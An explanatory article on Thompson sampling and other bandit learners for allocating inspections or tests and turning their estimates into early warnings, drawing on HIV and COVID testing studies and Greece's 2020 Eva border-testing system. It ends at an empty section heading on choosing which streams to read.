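# Thompson sampling and other bandit learners under sparse, biased or manipulated field feedback, and what this means for early warning

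## How a bandit learner works and what a warning system asks of it

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options whose values are not known in advance. The decision-maker can try only one or a few options at a time, and learns about an option only by trying it. The name comes from the slot machine, once nicknamed the one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to decide with each coin whether to play the machine that has paid best so far or find out whether another pays better. Researchers have worked on the problem since the Second World War, and interest grew sharply once websites could run many small experiments, such as testing which advertisement to show.

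Field inspection poses the same problem. A health department with one testing van and dozens of neighbourhoods, or a food agency with far more plants than inspectors, sends a team to one site today and uses the result to decide where to send it tomorrow. The algorithm that makes this choice is the learner. Each site is an arm, named after the lever of a slot machine, and the result from the site (a laboratory test, an inspection finding or a user's flag) is the field feedback. The learner gets no results from the sites it passed over, which is the main difference between its data and those of an ordinary survey.

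Thompson sampling is one of the oldest methods for the problem. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics then largely ignored it, although several rediscovered it independently, until two influential articles showed how well it performed in practice. Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe have used it since.

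An early warning system must tell people that a risk has risen while they can still do something about it. A learner that assigns inspectors to sites every day also keeps a running estimate of the risk at each site, and those estimates could perhaps be used to trigger warnings. An error in a field report would distort the estimate for that site. It would also change which sites the learner selects afterwards, so the learner might not collect the data that could have exposed the error.

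### Thompson sampling for yes/no findings

Suppose every inspection ends in a hit (the team finds the problem it is looking for) or a miss, and site k has an unknown hit rate θₖ between 0 and 1. The learner represents uncertainty about θₖ with a probability distribution, called the prior before any data are collected and the posterior afterwards. For yes/no findings, the convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose two parameters behave like counts of hits and misses. Its mean is α/(α+β), and it narrows as α+β grows. The flat prior Beta(1, 1) makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible at the start.

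Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw one random value from the current distribution of every site.
2. Inspect the site with the highest draw.
3. If the inspection is a hit, add one to that site's α; if it is a miss, add one to its β. Leave all other sites as they were.

The posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. Each draw is a plausible value of the hit rate, not a simulated inspection result. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two, which they think is a common mistake.

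Thompson sampling's main property is that, because of the random draws, the learner picks each site with exactly the probability that the site has the highest rate, given the data so far and the model. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The learner has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. There is little reason to try the second arm again, because it is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third could still be the best. A greedy rule, which always takes the arm with the highest estimate, would probably never return to the third arm. Another common rule takes the greedy choice most of the time and otherwise picks at random, so it tries the second arm as often as the third when it picks at random.

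Early luck can also keep a greedy rule on a worse arm. In ten thousand simulated runs with three arms whose true success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Russo and colleagues found that the greedy rule did not always end on the best arm. If the worst arm happens to succeed in the first two rounds, its estimate rises above the 0.5 estimate for the untested arms, and the rule keeps choosing it. By the thousandth round, Thompson sampling was choosing the best arm in the overwhelming majority of runs.

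A field visit usually yields a batch of results, which hardly complicates the update. If a team runs m tests at a site and x come back positive, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α+x, β+m−x). Gonsalves, Copple and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bayesian adaptive algorithms for locating HIV mobile testing services* that a spreadsheet can run the whole procedure.

The prior can also include local knowledge. In *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023) used Thompson sampling to place pop-up COVID-19 tests at seven library branches in Columbus, Ohio, in the autumn of 2021. They set the priors from earlier test events, expert advice and local infection and vaccination rates. Two branches started at Beta(6,54), as if staff had already seen 6 positives in 60 tests. The algorithm first picked the branch with the lowest assumed positivity, 5.5%. Because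 Thompson sampling compares one random draw per site, it sometimes picks sites that look unpromising, and so keeps learning about them.

### Two sites worked through

Two sites, A and B, both start from a Beta(1,1) prior. Inspectors have visited each site 20 times, with 2 hits at A and 1 at B. The posterior for A is Beta(3,19), with a mean of 3/22 (13.6%), and the posterior for B is Beta(2,20), with a mean of 2/22 (9.1%). Both posteriors are wide, with central 95% intervals of about 3% to 30% for A and about 1% to 24% for B.

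The two distributions overlap so much that a draw from B beats a draw from A with probability 0.30, so Thompson sampling would send the next team to B with that probability. If the team reports a miss, B moves to Beta(2,21) and its chance of being chosen in the following round falls only to 0.29. If the team reports a hit, B moves to Beta(3,20) and the chance rises to 0.48. Where hits are rare, each miss changes the probabilities only slightly, but a single hit can redirect a good part of the inspection effort, which is desirable as long as the hit is real.

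### UCB and regret

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods reach the same balance without random draws. They add an allowance for uncertainty to each site's estimate and choose the site with the highest total. In the best-known version the learner inspects the site with the largest value of

mₖ + √(2 ln t / nₖ)

where mₖ is the share of hits among the inspections of site k so far, nₖ is the number of those inspections, and t is the number of inspections at all sites together. The allowance shrinks as a site's own count grows and creeps up while the learner is looking elsewhere, so every site gets another turn eventually.

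A and B have the same allowance, about 0.61, because both have had 20 visits. Their totals are 0.71 and 0.66, so UCB is certain to send the next team to A. B's total would overtake A's only after three misses in a row at A. The allowance is six times the higher hit rate because the formula has to hold for any reward between 0 and 1, which makes it much larger than necessary when hits are rare. This version of UCB therefore keeps exploring for a long time when the events it looks for are rare.

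Researchers compare such methods by their regret, the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the truly best arm. In round t, when the learner chooses arm xₜ, the regret is

maxₖ θₖ − θₓₜ

and the total regret is the sum over the horizon T, the number of rounds in which the learner chooses. If the true rates at A and B are 10% and 5%, each visit to B costs 0.05 of a hit on average, and the 0.30 chance of going there next makes the expected regret of the next round 0.015. A good learner drives the regret per round towards zero. In the simulations of Russo and colleagues Thompson sampling did so and the greedy rule did not.

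To keep regret low, a learner only has to estimate B's rate well enough to rank it below A. Each further visit to B to determine whether its rate is 5% or 1% adds to the regret, so the estimates for low-ranking sites stay rough.

### Why finding cases is not yet warning

Rayo and colleagues say they designed their algorithm to find as many infections as possible, not to estimate how common infection was around each library. The number of positives at a site depends partly on prevalence and partly on who turns up, so a neighbourhood with fewer infections may yield more diagnoses if its residents are keener to get tested or have nowhere else to go.

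The study is also too small to show how well the search worked. The algorithm made only four site choices, all in the last two weeks. In that period, 6 of 106 tests (5.7%) were positive, while the surrounding county's daily rate was between 8.9% and 10%. Among people with symptoms, 4 of 23 (17.4%) tested positive, which Rayo and colleagues considered encouraging when compared with the county's rate. But most people tested at the libraries had no symptoms, so neither figure is directly comparable with the county's rate, and Rayo and colleagues claim only that the approach is feasible.

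In a larger simulation, Gonsalves and colleagues built a hypothetical city of 36 zones in which undetected HIV never affected more than 3% of residents. Each method chose one zone a day for 25 tests, over 180 days. Thompson sampling, starting from a Beta(1,1) prior for every zone, found 78 cases on average. That was 55.1% of the 142 found by a benchmark given the worst-affected zone each day, a respectable result for a method that starts with no information.

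The same posteriors would give poor warnings for much of the run. After one visit with 25 negative tests, a zone's posterior is Beta(1,26). Its mean is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is higher than any prevalence the simulation allowed. A zone the van has never visited has a mean of 50%. These inflated means help the search because they send the van to unfamiliar zones, but anyone who read them as risk estimates would raise the alarm across most of the city in the first weeks.

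Letting sites inform one another is part of the remedy. Gonsalves and colleagues also tried a spatial model that estimates a shared city-wide level and the differences between zones, so that tests in one zone sharpen the estimates for all. It found 93 cases, or 65.3% of the benchmark. Its advantage was just as large when neighbouring zones had nothing in common, which suggests that most of the gain came from the shared level. The model also bases a seldom-visited zone's estimate on data from elsewhere instead of on an arbitrary prior, which matters more for warning than the fifteen extra cases.

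A warning system must also detect changes quickly. Detection delay is the time between a real change in risk and the alarm, and it can be very long at a site the learner rarely visits. If the learner visits a site in one round out of a hundred and the hit rate there rises to 20%, the first hit after the rise takes 500 rounds on average, unless the learner starts visiting more often in the meantime.

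### A rule for raising the alarm

Good estimates still need a rule that turns them into warnings. Weather forecasters have a simple one. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user who can take precautions at cost C and will otherwise suffer a loss L if the event happens. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. The user should therefore act when pL exceeds C, or in other words when

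p > C / L

If precautions cost a tenth of the loss they avoid, the threshold for taking them is a 10% chance of the event. Users have different thresholds for the same event, so a yes-or-no forecast cannot serve them all.

With C/L = 0.1 and p taken as the posterior mean, the cost-loss rule gives a warning at A (13.6%) but not at B (9.1%). The warning at A depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the agency knew from experience that about one inspection in twenty is a hit, and had started from Beta(1,19). After the same 20 visits, A would stand at Beta(3,37), with a mean of 7.5%, and would get no warning, although it would still rank above B. Thompson sampling depends on how the sites compare, whereas the cost-loss rule depends on the level of each estimate. An inspection method that misses half of all real problems at every site would halve every estimate without changing the order of the sites,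 so the estimate for a site with a true rate of 15% would settle at 7.5%, below the 10% threshold.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extend the rule to any number of warning levels. They define an early warning system as a tool that combines predictive information about the hazard with the losses for each pairing of warning and outcome, then issues the warning with the lowest expected loss. With one warning level, one type of event and precautions that avert the whole loss, this means warning when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. They compared their approach with a UK Met Office tool that uses the share of computer forecasts predicting heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain. In records for Devon, these raw shares were unreliable, and warnings based on them led to higher losses than warnings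 based on probabilities corrected against past rainfall. A bandit learner's posterior needs the same check against outcomes before anyone uses it with a warning threshold.

For rare events even the lowest expected loss may be the wrong target. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sorts outcomes by the hit rate H, here the share of real events that a warning preceded, and the false alarm rate F, the share of uneventful occasions on which a warning went out anyway. With s the frequency of the event and r the ratio C/L, and as long as s is below r, warnings beat never acting only if

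H / F > [r / (1−r)] × [(1−s) / s]

For an event that happens on one day in thirty, with r = 0.1, the hit rate has to be more than 3.2 times the false alarm rate. For one day in three hundred, the factor is 33. As events become rarer, a user who minimises expected loss issues hardly any warnings. Many users, however, care more about avoiding a ruinous total. In Stephenson's example, expected loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08, where the curve he assumes gives a hit rate of a little under half. Large total losses are least likely at a false alarm rate of 0.23, where the hit rate is about three quarters. An agency that wants protection against the worst case should therefore accept more false alarms than the cost-loss rule allows.

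### Inverse propensity weighting

Even accurate reports can mislead if one simply averages them, because a learner tends to abandon a site after a run of bad luck there and so never collects the findings that would have corrected the average. The standard correction uses the propensity, the probability with which the learner chose a given arm at a given time. Inverse propensity weighting divides each observation by its propensity, so that rarely chosen arms count in full. Write pₜ(k) for the propensity of site k in round t and rₜ for the finding in that round (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss). The estimate of the site's rate is then

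(1/T) × Σₜ 1[xₜ = k] × rₜ / pₜ(k)

where 1[xₜ = k] equals 1 in the rounds when the learner inspected site k and 0 in all others. A hit at B in the next round would count as 1/0.30, or 3.3 hits, and a hit at A as 1/0.70, or 1.4. The estimate is right on average: if B's true rate is 5%, the next round contributes 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.30, which is 5% again.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Over a thousand rounds with B's propensity held at 0.30, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. With a propensity of 0.01 it is about 7 points, which is larger than the rate being estimated. The method also requires that every site keeps some chance of selection and that someone records the propensities. Thompson sampling meets the first condition, though the chance can become very small, and repeated draws from the posterior can estimate the propensity as accurately as needed. UCB does not meet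 the first condition because it chooses one site with certainty. Every other site has a propensity of zero, and weighting cannot correct for inspections that had no chance of happening.

### What can go wrong with field feedback

Weighting corrects one fault in field feedback, but several others need different treatment. Scarce feedback is accurate but limited, like the single hit in 20 visits that leaves B's rate anywhere between 1% and 24%. Late feedback arrives after the learner has made further choices using an outdated posterior. Selective feedback exists only for the arms the learner chose, so a lack of reports may mean low risk or few visits. Misspecification occurs when the learner's statistical model does not match the process that produces the reports, for example when it treats a test that misses half of all infections as perfect. Falsified feedback comes from someone who alters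 or invents reports, which is called reward poisoning when the purpose is to steer the learner. One false report at B raises the chance that the learner chooses B in the next round from 0.29 to 0.48. Inverse propensity weighting increases the distortion, since an invented hit at a site with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 hits in the estimate.

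## Border testing in Greece in 2020, with few positives and late results

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists without enough coronavirus tests for all of them. Its laboratories used PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material, and new PCR machines took three to six months to arrive. The government first planned to test arrivals at random, but from 6 August to 1 November it instead used a bandit learner nicknamed Eva to choose which passengers to test at all 40 points of entry. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva, which they designed, and estimate how well it worked.

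In August and September about 41,800 households a day announced their arrival, and Greece tested about 17% of arriving households. About 2 tests in 1,000 were positive, and laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return a result. Unlike the library testing in Ohio, which only had to find infections, Eva also had to keep an up-to-date estimate of the infection rate among travellers from each country, so that the government could tighten the entry rules when a country became riskier.

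### Traveller types as arms

Every household had to complete a form at least a day before arrival, giving its region of origin and the age group and gender of the person who filled it in. The 17,000 regions, ten age groups and three gender options made more than 500,000 possible kinds of traveller, far too many to treat each as a separate arm with about 5,300 tests a day.

Eva started with one arm per country, about 170 in a typical fortnight. Once a week it searched for groups within a country that tested positive more often than the country's estimate implied. It used LASSO regression, which predicts each test result from many factors but penalises large coefficients, so most become exactly zero. The factors were the country's estimate, the region of origin, and age and gender within each country. A group with a positive coefficient became a separate arm. If travellers from Madrid had a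 positive coefficient, for example, Eva split Spain into "Madrid" and "not Madrid".

Over the whole season, the procedure selected only a few regions and never an age group or gender. Bastani and colleagues suspect that age and gender were never selected because one person entered them on the form for the whole household, so they often did not describe the traveller who was tested.

### Sharing information between types

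Eva discarded results from tests more than 16 days old because infection rates changed too quickly for older results to be a good guide. Laboratories could take two days to return results, so the usable window was about 14 days. This short window left the data sparse. On one typical day it held 64,161 results, which had to cover every type.

For most countries, the raw share of positive tests was useless as an estimate of prevalence. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues compared raw shares with a deliberately naive rule that estimated zero prevalence for every country. In the two weeks before 1 September, the raw shares had the larger average squared error. The gap implied that they were typically off by at least 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical prevalence of 0.2%.

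Eva therefore used empirical Bayes estimation, which gives every type the same prior and fits that prior to the data. It computed the average positive share across types, estimated how much their underlying rates varied, and used the Beta(α, β) distribution with that mean and spread. After x positives in n tests, a type's posterior mean is (α + x) / (α + β + n). This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the type's own positive share, with more weight on the type's own share as n grows.

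Suppose the fitted prior is Beta(0.4, 199.6), which has a mean of 0.2% and carries as much weight as 200 tests. A country with 1 positive in 50 tests and a country with 40 in 2,000 both have a raw share of 2%, but the estimate is 0.56% for the first and 1.84% for the second. A country with no tests starts at 0.2%, whereas a flat prior would start it at 50%.

Pooling also delays warnings about small countries. With the same prior, if the true prevalence in a previously untested country is 1%, Eva needs about 120 tests on average before its estimate passes 0.5%. The method also works best when there are many types to learn from, but Eva fitted separate priors for countries under different entry rules, and the group whose travellers had to bring a negative test never had more than ten countries.

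The designers considered a more flexible method, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. To test how stable it was, they added one invented positive from one country to 67,154 real results and retrained the model. Estimates for other countries changed by between an 81% fall and a 504% rise. The estimate that fell 81% had been above 3%, high enough to merit talks about restrictions, so a single case from elsewhere could have cancelled a warning. Bastani and colleagues prove that the largest such fall in the pooled estimates shrinks towards zero as the number of types grows.

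### Allocating tests while results are outstanding

Internet connections at remote ports were unreliable, so Eva chose all of each day's tests at the start of the day, a constraint researchers call batching. Up to two days' worth of earlier tests, perhaps 10,000, could still be in the laboratories at that point, a problem known as delayed feedback.

Eva ranked types by an optimistic Gittins index. The Gittins index of an arm, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the guaranteed payoff that would be exactly as attractive as continuing with the uncertain arm. It is hard to compute exactly, so the optimistic version assumes that the learner will know the arm's true rate after a few more steps, in Eva's case after one. With θ for the unknown prevalence, m for its estimate, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for the weight of future findings, the index λ solves

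λ = (1 − γ) m + γ E[max(λ, θ)]

Uncertainty raises the index because the maximum depends on θ only when θ is higher than λ. With γ = 0.5, a type with an estimate of 0.2% has an index of 0.28% if the estimate is based on the equivalent of 200 tests, and 0.23% if it is based on the equivalent of 2,000.

If the index stayed fixed while no results arrived during the day, the type with the highest index at dawn would keep receiving tests until its passengers ran out. Eva avoided this with certainty-equivalent updates. For each test still awaiting a result, it added the posterior mean m to α and 1 − m to β, which narrows the distribution without changing the estimate. With 100 tests outstanding, Beta(0.4, 199.6) becomes Beta(0.6, 299.4). The mean stays at 0.2%, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.26 percentage points. This lowers the index, so the next test can go to another type.

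Bastani and colleagues recomputed the allocation for 1 September with and without these updates. Estimated prevalence was 2.89 per 1,000 for country A and 0.54 per 1,000 for country J. Without the updates, the algorithm would have tested about 30% of the arrivals from A and over half of those from J. With them, it tested nearly everyone from A and very few from J.

Two further adjustments kept data coming in from apparently safe countries. Each morning Eva multiplied α and β by a constant, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, which made its estimates for every type more uncertain. The designers tuned this constant so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight. When travellers of the highest-ranked type were due at several ports, Eva assigned the test to the port with the most tests left, because some rarer nationalities arrived only at ports with little capacity.

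Because of exploration, about 40% of tests after mid-August went to passengers whom a greedy rule would have passed over, most of them from medium-risk types. The estimated prevalence among the passengers tested was about a fifth lower than under the greedy rule, but exploration gave the government recent data on countries where infections might suddenly rise.

### The designers' reasons for not using Thompson sampling

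The designers chose Gittins indices mainly because officials could understand them. An index is a single fixed score that combines a type's estimated prevalence with its uncertainty. Thompson sampling makes random draws, and the version they considered used a logistic regression whose posterior is hard to display because it covers many coefficients at once. Some officials thought exploration tests were wasteful until they saw from charts that a country with a wide interval could be risky.

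This argument is about ease of explanation and does not show which method finds more infections. It is also weaker against the simpler form of Thompson sampling, which could have drawn from the separate beta posteriors Eva already kept for each type. Officials would have seen the same chart of estimates and intervals, and only the random draws would have needed explaining.

Thompson sampling also works better with batches, since a fresh draw for each test spreads the day's tests over several types. It would still explore too much when results are late, because outstanding tests would not narrow the posterior, but certainty-equivalent updates could correct that as well. Eva still used some randomness when it picked individual passengers. It set how many passengers of a type to test at a port, then chose them at random, so the share tested gives each passenger's probability of being tested,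 or propensity, which the later evaluation needed.

### How many negative tests make a country safe

The Greek taskforce typically began to discuss restrictions when a country's estimated prevalence passed 0.5%. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n independent tests contain no positive is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude 0.5% at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 598 tests. Eva's floor of 500 falls slightly short: a country at exactly 0.5% would produce no positive in 500 tests 8% of the time.

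In a country with the typical prevalence of 0.2%, 600 tests would all be negative only 30% of the time. If one is positive, it takes about 950 tests to rule out a prevalence of 0.5%. If Greece had spread its tests evenly and ignored the search for infected travellers, the 64,161 results in a typical window would have been enough for 600 tests on each of about 107 traveller types. But travellers came from about 170 countries, and too few people arrived from many of them to reach 600 tests. For those countries, the pooled estimate depended largely on the assumption that they resembled the others.

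The same scarcity limits how well the 0.5% threshold separates safe countries from dangerous ones. With the Beta(0.4, 199.6) prior and 500 tests, the estimate exceeds 0.5% only if at least four tests are positive.

| True prevalence | Chance that the estimate exceeds 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.6% | 35% |
| 1% | 74% |

A country slightly above the threshold would therefore go unnoticed in most fortnights, while about two in a hundred ordinary countries would appear above it by chance at any given time. It was sensible to treat 0.5% as a reason for discussion rather than an automatic alarm.

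### From estimate to restriction

Travellers from white-listed countries could enter Greece freely, subject to Eva's tests. Those from grey-listed countries had to show a negative PCR test taken before the journey. Foreigners from countries on the black list, which Greece adopted from the European Union, could not enter. Eva proposed countries for grey-listing, and the taskforce and the prime minister's office decided. The system had no explicit cost-loss threshold because officials preferred to keep this discretion, and the designers struggled to get them to say how many lost tourists they would accept to prevent a given number of infections.

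Several delays came between a rise in infections and a restriction. Suppose prevalence in a country jumps from 0.2% to 2% while Eva tests 500 of its travellers a fortnight. Most results in the window are old at first, so with the same prior the expected estimate takes a little over three days of new tests to pass 0.5%, and the laboratory adds up to two days. After a jump to 1%, the total is about nine days. Eva would send more tests to the country as positives came in, which would shorten the wait. But travellers needed notice of changed rules, and the government had to settle the lists a week ahead.

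Grey-listing also changed the data that Eva collected. Bastani and colleagues estimate that one week after Greece listed a country, the listing had cut arrivals from there by 39% and prevalence among those who still came by 44%. Eva was then measuring infection among people who had already passed a test, so Greece could not tell from a low estimate whether the country had become safe again. Of the ten countries that Greece grey-listed, only the Netherlands came off the list before the season ended.

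Officials could also combine the estimates with travellers' destinations to work out which areas of Greece were likely to receive the most infected visitors, and send mobile testing teams there.

### Infections found, compared with simpler rules

To judge Eva, the designers estimated how many infections other rules would have found with the same number of tests at each port. They used inverse propensity weighting, which does not assume that Eva's own estimates were right. They compared Eva with random testing and with three rules that test travellers in proportion to a published figure for their country: cases per head, deaths per head, or the share of tests that were positive. The table gives the infections each rule would have found as a percentage of those Eva found, with standard errors.

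| Alternative rule | August–September | Eva's advantage | October | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 1.85 times | 73.4% (±11.0) | 1.36 times |
| Cases per head | 69.0% (±9.4) | 1.45 times | 91.5% (±11.7) | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per head | 72.7% (±10.6) | 1.37 times | 88.8% (±10.5) | 1.13 times |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 1.25 times | 87.1% (±10.4) | 1.14 times |

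Eva's advantage over random testing in peak season is well supported. The 95% interval around the 54.1% corresponds to an advantage of about 1.4 to 2.7 times. The interval for the smallest peak-season advantage, 1.25 times, barely excludes no advantage. In October, none of the three rules based on public data differs clearly from Eva. The standard errors come from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller.

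Eva gained less in October because Greece could then test about 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. Choosing whom to test matters less as the share tested grows, and makes no difference if everyone is tested. The paper reports ratios of two to four, but only for the busiest days. The Greek news site Proto Thema, relaying an editorial in *Nature*, applied that range to the whole peak season, which overstates the average of 1.85.

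Some choices in the comparison favoured the alternatives. The alternatives used public figures that others had cleaned up afterwards, whereas officials in 2020 would have had to use the raw ones. Between mid-April and early July, 51% of countries' daily testing figures and 12% of their daily death figures were undefined, and in late May Spain reported a large negative number of deaths to correct an earlier total. The designers also assumed that grey-listing decisions would have been the same under every alternative.

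However, the alternatives were not especially hard to beat. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta themselves call random testing "a weak benchmark" in a later chapter, *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. The rules based on public data allocated tests in proportion to a published figure and ignored earlier border results. The evaluation did not compare Eva with a greedy rule or Thompson sampling that used the same border results. It is therefore good evidence that recent tests of travellers are more useful than public statistics, but it does not show how much Eva's exploration rule contributed.

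### Could public data have given the same warnings?

Bastani and colleagues also tried to predict from public data which countries were above 0.5%. They trained models on two weeks of data on cases, deaths, tests and the share of tests that were positive. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a high-risk country above a low-risk one. Four models scored between 0.504 and 0.523, where random guessing would score 0.5. A fifth, which also included a separate effect for each country, scored 0.622.

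These scores are weaker evidence against public data than they appear, because the "true" answers came from Eva's own estimates. As the 500-test example showed, a country at 0.6% could count as low-risk about two times in three, and no predictor can match labels that depend so much on chance. The test also reduces each estimate to a yes or no at one threshold. Public data look more useful in the comparison of testing rules, where rules based on them would have found 1.3 to 1.5 times as many infections as random testing in peak season. Published figures therefore contained some information about which travellers were infected, though less than Eva's own tests did.

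The designers suggest two reasons it was so weak. People who flew to Greece that summer differed from their home populations. German visitors, for instance, were younger than German adults in general. Public data also lagged behind infections, because infected people take days to develop symptoms and countries took more time to report cases.

To measure how far public case data lagged behind Eva's estimates, the designers found the shift in each country's case data, from 1 to 20 days, that best matched the days when Eva's estimate was above its median for the summer. They then put the countries into three groups. Of the 25 countries listed, ten had a delay of 1 day, eleven had 9 days and four had 16. Nine days is the most common value and also the median, as Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Bastani's business school, reported. In the workshop abstract *Deploying a Machine Learning System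 for COVID-19 Testing in Greece*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta claim that Eva identified unusually high prevalence nine days earlier "for most countries". That holds only if the four countries with 16-day delays are counted too, and the delay was only 1 day for ten countries, including the United Kingdom.

The nine days are also not a recorded gap between two alarms. A country is above the summer's median about half the time, whereas a warning concerns unusual peaks. The nine-day figure is also the best of 20 shifts, chosen using only 70 to 90 daily observations per country, which were based on overlapping two-week windows. With so few data, chance could have considerably affected which shift came out best.

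### The infections that early restrictions kept out

The designers used the nine-day figure to estimate the effect of early grey-listing. They modelled how many people would have travelled in the meantime if the government had restricted the same countries nine days later, and how many of them would have been infected. They estimate that in peak season, acting earlier kept out infected travellers equal to 6.7% (±1.2) of the number Eva's testing found. The October figure was 6.8% (±0.5). As a share of all infected travellers, both percentages would be smaller, because the testing did not find everyone who was infected.

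The standard errors cover mistakes in the two prediction models but not the assumption that the government would otherwise have waited nine days. For Poland, which Greece grey-listed on 3 October, the calculation uses a nine-day advantage for Eva, even though Poland belongs to the group where case data were only one day behind. The October estimate comes from Poland and the last days of the Czech Republic's nine-day period, so it probably overstates the benefit. Greece had also grey-listed Bulgaria, Romania and the Netherlands before Eva's full deployment on 6 August. Any benefit also depends on how much Eva's estimates influenced officials' decisions, since they weighed other considerations too.

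### Who has checked the results

Every estimate of Eva's success comes from the team that built it. The paper declares that Drakopoulos was an unpaid adviser to the Greek government at the time and that five of his co-authors sat on the national COVID-19 taskforce. According to MIT LIDS, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Drakopoulos ended up running major parts of Greece's border strategy. These ties do not make the figures wrong, and the designers have published their code along with data grouped by country, port and two-day period. But replicating the results exactly requires the detailed records, which researchers can use only with permission from the Greek civil protection ministry.

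Outside commentary has been favorable but has added no new measurements. A commentary in *Nature*, which Low (2021) reposted, credited Eva with markedly improving testing efficiency and helping to keep Greece's borders open safely. The journal's editorial, *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), urged scientists to help lay the legal, ethical and logistical groundwork for such systems. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that Bastani made the code open source so that other countries could adapt it, but the designers' later chapter describes no second deployment.

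Eva also worked with unusually trustworthy field feedback. Medical staff took the samples, laboratories under government contract analysed them, and nobody is known to have tampered with the results. Eva's model treated every positive as a real infection, but prevalence was so low that a test giving one false positive per 1,000 would account for half of the positives in a typical country. A few deliberately falsified reports could also have distorted the estimates. With the prior used above, a country with one true positive in 500 tests has an estimate of 0.20%, and three invented positives would raise it to 0.63%, enough to start a discussion about restrictions.

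## Thompson sampling as a change detector when few sensors can be read

Eva kept its estimates current by using only about the last 14 days of results. A learner that never discards anything reacts much more slowly to a change. Suppose a site has had 10 hits in 1,000 inspections under a Beta(1,1) prior, which gives a posterior mean of 1.1%, and its hit rate then jumps from 1% to 10%. After n more inspections, the expected posterior mean is

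(11 + 0.1n) / (1,002 + n)

This passes 5% only after about 780 inspections. By then the posterior's 95% interval runs from about 4% to 6%, far below the true rate of 10%. The interval is narrow but wrong because the learner's model assumes that the rate never changes, so each of the thousand old results counts as much as a new one.

A sliding window uses only the most recent results. If the learner averages the last 200 inspections, the expected average n inspections after the jump is (0.1n + 0.01(200 − n)) / 200, which passes 5% after about 90 inspections.

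### The price of forgetting

A shorter window reacts faster still, but its average is noisier and produces more false alarms. The table shows how three windows respond to the same jump from 1% to 10%, with an alarm whenever the average exceeds 5%.

| Window | Inspections after the jump until the expected average passes 5% | Average gap between false alarms if the rate stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 inspections | 23 | 1,400 inspections |
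| 100 inspections | 45 | 36,000 inspections |
| 200 inspections | 89 | 3 million inspections |

With a window of 50, three chance hits are enough to trigger an alarm. An agency that watched 100 unchanged sites this way would have a false alarm about once every 14 rounds of inspections.

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old results. Before adding a new result, the learner multiplies its old counts of hits and misses by a constant slightly below 1. With a constant of 0.995, the weights add up to the equivalent of 200 inspections, and the discounted average passes 5% about 120 inspections after the jump.

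A learner can also discount the counts of sites it did not visit. The posteriors for those sites then widen and drift back towards the prior, so Thompson sampling eventually returns to them. But the drift can cause false warnings, as it did at unvisited zones in the HIV simulation. If the site with 10 hits in 1,000 inspections goes unvisited for 1,000 rounds, discounting leaves about 0.07 hits and 6.6 misses. Adding back the Beta(1,1) prior gives a mean of 12%. With a 10% threshold, that is enough for a warning under the cost-loss rule, even though there is no new data from the site.

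### Measuring the evidence for a change

Change detection methods measure how strongly the data suggest that a change has happened. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the field, which began with industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

The basic quantity is the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), the probability of a result x after the change divided by its probability before. If the hit rate goes from 1% to 10%, a hit has a ratio of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and a miss has a ratio of 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. In the simplest methods, the user has to specify both rates in advance.

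The CuSum (cumulative sum) method adds up the logarithms of these ratios and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Whenever the total falls below zero, CuSum resets it to zero, so a long quiet period cannot hold back a later alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts method keeps a statistic R, which starts at 0 and changes with each result:

R ← (R + 1) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

Researchers judge a detector by its detection delay and its average run length (ARL), the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For long run lengths, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

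log(ARL) / I

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio of one observation after the change. For measurements with normal noise of standard deviation 1 and a mean that shifts by 1.5, I is 1.5²/2 = 1.125. An ARL of 1,000 then implies a delay of about 6 observations. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, to about 12.

### Choosing which streams to read

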